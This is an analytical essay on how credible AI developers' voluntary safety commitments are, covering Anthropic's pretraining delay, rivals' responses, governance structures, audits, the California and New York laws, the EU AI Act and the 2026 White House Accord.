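Anthropic's shares had been trading for only eleven days when Amodei's essay appeared. They opened about 7 per cent higher and were up 15.9 per cent, at $106.45, by the time MarketBeat published its automated report, *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*. The rise is poor evidence that investors rewarded restraint, or even that they did not expect it to be expensive.

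Technology shares were recovering from a fall. Anthropic's had already risen 11 per cent on the previous trading day, according to finanzen.at's *MÄRKTE USA/Technologie-Werte sorgen für Erholung an der Wall Street* (2026), and Alphabet, Google's parent company, gained more than 7 per cent on the day of the essay (Expansión's *Wall Street rebota con Anthropic y Nvidia, pero cierra noviembre en rojo* (2026)). Funds that track MSCI's share indexes also had to buy Anthropic's stock that day. The delay was not entirely new to investors either, because Anthropic had disclosed in the prospectus it filed on 26 October that it was postponing pretraining for more than a month, as Tech Trenches points out.

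By contrast, a large fund of semiconductor shares fell 4.4 per cent on the next trading day after Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, in September, according to Asianet Newsable's *S&P 500, Nasdaq, Dow Drop On Chipmaker Weakness, Treasury Yield Pressure*. Investors may have expected a slower industry to buy fewer chips, but rising bond yields were also pushing down share prices.

Google meanwhile released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Google said in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* that the model ranked third on a widely used index of AI ability. Developers plan such releases well in advance, so the timing does not show that Google was taking advantage of Anthropic's delay. Google also held back Argon, its most powerful Gemini 4 model, offering it only to selected organisations,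 according to Punto Informatico.

### How rivals answered the call to slow down

In his September essay, Amodei asked companies to let independent evaluators work inside them, asked governments and industry to manage the pace of AI together, and urged the United States to coordinate with China. Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) posted "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the industry needed "to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

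These statements committed nobody to a particular delay. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he said, the call was either an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour or election propaganda. He also argued that slowing down would let China catch up. Amodei himself had written that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed, and Berkowitz found no similar movement among Chinese developers.

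Meta declined to join the call. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns. Musk supported the call but did not announce a delay. Microsoft published a draft policy requiring its AI systems to remain under human oversight, but the policy did not address how fast the company would build them.

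OpenAI paused eight days after Altman's endorsement, but it did so because of an incident. Its clearest response to the call came on 22 November, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to pass a common limit until they can monitor their models better. The limit would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text or code. OpenAI published its own scores. *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, in Hindustan Times, gives them as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for a recent milestone, on a logarithmic scale where lower is better. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the models typically gave the correct next piece a probability of about 37 and 47 per cent respectively.

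Publishing these figures had a disadvantage for OpenAI, because it showed competitors where the company stood. But the proposal did not define the milestone or name anyone to verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Scores from different companies may also be hard to compare, because each company divides text into pieces in its own way. OpenAI said in *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". It complained that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

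### Limits on weapons and surveillance

Developers have also limited what customers may do with their models. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on software to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. That October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but also that it lacked some required certifications.

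Google removed the pledge in February 2025, after six years and eight months. To explain the change, Hassabis and another Google executive, James Manyika, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. OpenAI had already dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*. The timing is consistent with competitive pressure, but it does not show that Google dropped the pledge to win this contract.

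Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors.

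In March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the government's measures against Anthropic and found that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public stance. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under another law while it considered the case.

Anthropic's rivals were ready to supply the Pentagon. xAI had already accepted all lawful uses, and OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the deadline. OpenAI said its agreement contained protections similar to Anthropic's, and after criticism it added more explicit language on domestic surveillance. If those protections hold, the Pentagon still faces limits similar to some of those Anthropic insisted on, even though rivals replaced it quickly.

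The lost contract was worth at most about 1 per cent of the $17 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported for a single quarter later in the year. The risk seemed much larger at the time, and Anthropic told the court that the label could cost it billions of dollars. The company also benefited somewhat, as Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps in the United States that weekend.

This is the clearest case of an AI developer keeping a limit despite a threat of punishment. Yet in the same week Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". One difference is that refusing a customer cost Anthropic revenue but did not slow its research. Its leaders may also have cared more about these two uses than about the terms of a general pause.

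### What the compliance studies measure

Two sets of voluntary commitments cover enough companies for researchers to compare the companies. In one, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including on security testing, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero.

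A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance. Some companies may protect their weights well but say little about it because details could help thieves. The scores therefore measure openness better than conduct, and a company that describes its precautions well may outscore one that takes better precautions.

The commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit led to a similar study. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues, graded twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents can kill. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would have reached only 52 per cent. Few companies said clearly at what point they would pause development.

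This study graded written promises, so it cannot show whether anyone kept them. Breaches have come to light one at a time. In August 2025, for example, 60 British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro months earlier without immediately publishing details of its safety tests. Most of these promises concern testing and disclosure, so even a perfect score would not show that a company had given up a profitable product.

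### Real restraint or cheap delay?

Outsiders cannot check most of what matters about the pauses. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw its original training schedule, and the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether computers stood idle or did other useful work, or whether a project described as safety research during the 14-day wait also improves the next model. Companies have a reason to announce a pause but no reason to disclose that they considered one and decided against it, so the known cases probably make them look more cautious than they are.

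Still, the delays are probably real. Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. OpenAI's pauses led to specific fixes, and both companies say they lost ground to competitors. The blogger thezvi considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, but grants in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own near-term disadvantage.

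Sceptics can argue that the delays cost little because they were short and the companies had other products to sell. If a new model would raise Anthropic's sales by 5 per cent, a six-week delay would cost about $390 million, or 2.3 per cent of a quarter's revenue. Better security also protects a company's own secrets from its rivals. The timing suited Anthropic too, because it had just listed its shares, and days before the listing a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that the company was not a safe AI developer.

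Both readings can be partly true. The pauses are good evidence that a developer will stop for days or weeks to fix a problem it thinks it can solve, even if rivals keep working, but weak evidence that it would stop for long if the problem proved hard and a competitor was about to overtake it. Anthropic may face that choice in January. If its safeguards are not ready and a rival has just released a stronger model, a further delay would be much better evidence of restraint than the first six weeks.

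## What makes a limit costly to break?

If Anthropic's safeguards are not ready in January, the company can extend its delay or decide that they are good enough after all. The temptation to do the latter depends partly on what others could do to the company afterwards.

### Customers who stop paying for trust

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argued that a seller will keep a promise that no court enforces if the extra profit it would lose later exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. In their account, this extra profit comes from customers, who pay a trusted seller more than its costs until they learn that it has cheated.

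Suppose that being trusted earns a firm an extra 3 a year and that cheating would earn it 20 once. At 10 per cent interest, 3 a year for ever is worth 3/0.10 = 30 today, so the firm keeps its promise. Now suppose rivals create a 15 per cent risk each year that the firm will lose its market even if it keeps its promise. The extra 3 a year is then worth only 3/(0.10 + 0.15) = 12, so cheating pays, as it would at any yearly risk above 5 per cent. Competition can thus weaken a firm's reason to protect its reputation even if customers trust it as much as before.

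For reputation to protect a promise, customers must also care about it. A company that buys Claude to write software gets the same product whether or not Anthropic kept a promise about training. If only a quarter of the premium depends on the limit, the firm loses 7.5 rather than 30 by breaking it, even without the added risk from rivals. Reputation therefore protects promises about the product, such as how a developer handles customers' data, better than promises that protect outsiders.

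### Hostages and bonds

A firm can also put something valuable at risk in advance. In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) studied companies that do this to reassure trading partners, for example by buying equipment that would lose its value if the deal ended. He compared such assets to the hostages that kings once exchanged, and pointed out that the best hostage is valuable to the giver but of little use to the holder, who may otherwise prefer to keep it.

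An AI developer could place shares in escrow, to be forfeited if it released a model without the promised safeguards. If skipping a six-week delay would bring in $390 million, as in the earlier example, and an arbiter had an even chance of proving the breach, the shares would have to be worth at least $780 million to deter it. A rival or campaign group that stood to receive the forfeited shares would have a reason to allege breaches that never happened, but if the recipient had no interest in the matter, perhaps nobody would pursue a real one.

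No leading developer appears to have posted such a bond. The obvious reason is the expense of losing it, but a developer may also doubt that it can define a breach years ahead. That doubt seems reasonable given Anthropic's trouble with its own capability thresholds.

### Promises made in front of an audience

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, argued that a government can make a threat credible by issuing it in public. Voters will punish a leader who threatens and then backs down, so a leader who does not intend to follow through has more reason to keep quiet. Political scientists call this loss of support an audience cost.

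Michael Tomz found in survey experiments published in 2007 that Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened an invader and then did nothing than of one who stayed out from the start. But historians and political scientists have struggled to find this effect in real crises. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders usually keep their threats vague, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it is consistent. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in 2012 that a president who backs down loses less support if he says he has new information.

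All three findings help explain why Anthropic could drop its promise to pause. It had called the policy a "living document", it said it changed the policy because of what it had learned, and many of the people best placed to punish it stood to gain from the change. Employees and investors own shares, which would probably be worth less if the company paused while its rivals did not. Critics punished Anthropic with bad publicity, but the change still went ahead. As with constitutions, punishment would be more likely if there were a clear line that outsiders could recognise and defend together.

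### Who has the power to decide?

A developer can instead give the decision to people who have less to gain from breaking the limit. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This protects directors who choose restraint but does little to require it. Delaware law gives them wide discretion over the balance, and only shareholders can sue over it. A company can also give up the status. xAI was founded as a benefit corporation in 2023 and had dropped that status by May 2024.

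Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, to be able to choose a majority of the board. The Trust could therefore replace directors who weakened the company's safety policy. It can also block some Risk Reports, but it cannot veto amendments to the policy; the board only has to consult it before making them. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' agreement.

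OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the directors of the operating company, and a committee of the foundation's board can require safety measures and stop a release. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. This commitment is stronger than an ordinary benefit corporation's duty because public officials can insist on it. But the two boards had nearly the same members at the time, so the foundation was largely overseeing itself.

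OpenAI also provides the best test of whether such powers work. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman, which it had the legal right to do. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. McCallum's objection to central bank independence applies here too, because anyone who can overpower the decision-maker can also undo the delegation. The dispute was not about a particular safety limit, but a board that ordered a long pause would face the same staff and investors.

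A stock market listing makes a limit harder to keep in some ways and harder to break in others. Anthropic's staff and shareholders can now see every day how a delay affects the share price, and shareholders who dislike restraint can press for new directors or sell. But listing makes the benefit duty easier to enforce. Shareholders in a private Delaware benefit corporation need 2 per cent of the shares to sue over it, whereas in a listed one they need only $2 million worth, or about 18,800 shares at the $106.45 that Anthropic's shares reached on 30 November. Listing also exposes the company to claims for misleading investors.

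### Auditors, evaluators and staff

All these people can punish only what they find out about. An auditor can tell them when a company breaks its limit, but an auditor the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories hired their own auditors. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59 per cent. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80 per cent less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was over, and the factories reduced their pollution.

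The factories had a numerical limit and a regulator who could close them down. Without these, even an honest audit may change little. Responsible Care's auditors mainly checked management systems, and introducing the audits had no discernible effect on emissions.

AI auditors also need to see models before they go on sale. Evaluators who worked inside a developer, as Amodei proposed in September, would have access much like an employee's. Unlike readers of published reports, they could notice that a pause had ended early or that a test had been cut short. But the company could withdraw their access, and evaluators who depend on its permission may hesitate to publish bad news. A contract that guaranteed access for a set period and the right to publish would reduce both problems.

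Staff already have that access, but they risk their jobs and shares by speaking out. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements let the company cancel former employees' vested shares if they criticised it. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those terms. California now lets employees sue if a developer retaliates against them for reporting certain dangers, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Developers also use contractors for some testing, but the law's drafters removed contractors from this protection before it passed.

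### Laws that hold developers to their own frameworks

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law applies to companies that train the most computationally demanding models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Under the statutory definition in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk includes a foreseeable contribution to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

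Under California law, a developer that fails to comply with its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis for the state legislature. Only the attorney general can seek the fine. The law also forbids developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

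Amending the framework is much easier than breaking it. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, a developer must review its framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a short reason. It doesn't need anyone's approval. Because SB 53 penalises a breach but allows amendment and repeal, a developer that wants to escape a limit has a further reason to rewrite it.

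The maximum fine of $1 million is also small. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in one quarter, which is more than $1 million every eight minutes. The California Legislature cut the maximum from $10 million while considering the bill, but even that would have been little more than an hour's revenue. An official finding that a company broke its own safety rules might worry the company more than the fine, because customers, staff and courts could all use the finding.

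New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The final act does not require third-party audits or protect whistleblowers, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

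New York adds a standing regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules as well as enforce the act. Large developers will pay for the office that oversees them, according to BillTrack50. A regulator that can add rules may be able to close gaps that developers find in the act.

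The European Union's AI Act regulates the contents of a framework more closely. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and can show they do so by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories promise not to proceed with a model unless they judge its risks acceptable and, with some exceptions, to use independent evaluators. Each company proposes its own standard of acceptable risk, but the European Commission can decide that the standard is too lax to satisfy the act.

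| Instrument | In effect | Who enforces it | Largest penalty | Outside check required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Financial regulator and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| EU AI Act, with its code | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | European Commission | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | Usually, for those who signed the code |
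| White House Accord | Signed September 2026 | Nobody | None | Yes, by an auditor the company chooses |

If a developer earned $17 billion a quarter for a year, a European fine could reach about $2 billion, two thousand times California's maximum for one violation. A fine that large could exceed the profit from skipping a delay, but it is unclear whether the Commission would impose it on an American company during a trade dispute.

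Illinois has gone beyond the other two states by requiring safety audits, and California passed laws in October 2026 that set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Such auditing measures may matter more than a larger fine if breaches would otherwise stay hidden. The standards auditors apply are still a weak point. Cofone argues in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (2026) that AI providers, rather than regulators, increasingly set the standards used to measure their systems.

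Older laws against deception can also make a promise binding. The Federal Trade Commission treats a broken promise to consumers as deceptive if the promise was likely to mislead them about something that mattered to their choices. It has used this power mostly in privacy cases. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the agency accused it of violating an earlier order about what the company told users. Investors can sue as well, but they usually have to show that a statement was false or misleading when the company made it, so a sincere promise that the company later abandons may not be grounds for a suit.

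Vague promises are even harder to enforce. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had deceived investors by promoting its code of ethics while its chief executive was breaking it. The court regarded the code as a statement of aspirations. A developer that says it "takes safety seriously" therefore takes much less legal risk than one that says it tested a model for six weeks.

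### Would enforcement lead companies to promise less?

If precise promises create liability, a careful lawyer will advise a company to make fewer of them. Something similar has happened with climate targets. The consultancy South Pole surveyed more than 1,200 companies in 2022 and found that about a quarter of those with science-based targets did not plan to publicise them. One likely reason is that they feared being accused of exaggeration.

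Anthropic's conduct gives the objection some support. In December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Two months later, it loosened the voluntary policy with version 3.0. The company gave other reasons for the change, and its concern about rivals explains more of it. But a developer has little reason to put its boldest promises in a legally binding document if it can leave them out.

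Fewer or weaker promises can still leave the public better off if developers are more likely to keep them. Suppose a developer promises a limit worth 10 to the public and has a 40 per cent chance of keeping it, so the promise is worth 4 on average. If enforcement raises that chance to 90 per cent, the public gains as long as the promised limit is still worth more than about 4.4. People also plan around promises, and those who took jobs at Anthropic because of its pledge to pause would have been better off with a weaker pledge that lasted. The policymaker in Barro and Gordon's model also does better by promising a target he can keep.

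The objection that enforcement discourages promises is strongest when a company can decline to promise anything. California and New York require large developers to publish a framework, but one with few commitments may be enough. A law that sets minimum contents for the framework limits how far a developer can weaken it. The law also binds rivals, so a developer that keeps its promises is at less of a disadvantage. Enforcing voluntary promises and requiring a minimum therefore work better together than either alone.

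### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

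The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the text. Each company agreed to four "layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking other systems
- an internal team to check that the controls work and fix any problems
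- an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure that the company acts on them

The signatories will also meet regularly to set standards. None of these commitments requires a company to delay a model or specifies a danger at which it should stop. Like Responsible Care, the Accord sets out how to manage risk but lets each company decide how much risk to accept. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) conclude in *AISN #83*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that the Accord goes little beyond what the companies had already promised.

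Nobody can enforce the Accord either. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text says only that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would make similar steps compulsory. If the Accord makes such a law seem less urgent, it will have worked as Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's theory of self-regulation predicts. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* warned the same month that treating voluntary commitments as a permanent substitute for law could leave nobody accountable after a decade.

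The provision for outside auditors is the most useful part of the Accord, but it is loosely drafted. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a method of testing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it does not say who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then certify them. Desai runs a business that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the Gujarat experiment supports her point.

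The companies could settle these questions at their regular meetings, but those meetings carry a legal risk. Plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring. Agreeing on how to choose an auditor should be easier to defend than agreeing on when to release a product.

Administration officials met the signatories on 3 December and announced deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same day. The deadlines add no penalty, but they make some failures easy to see, because in January anyone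 will be able to ask each of the six companies for the name of its auditor.
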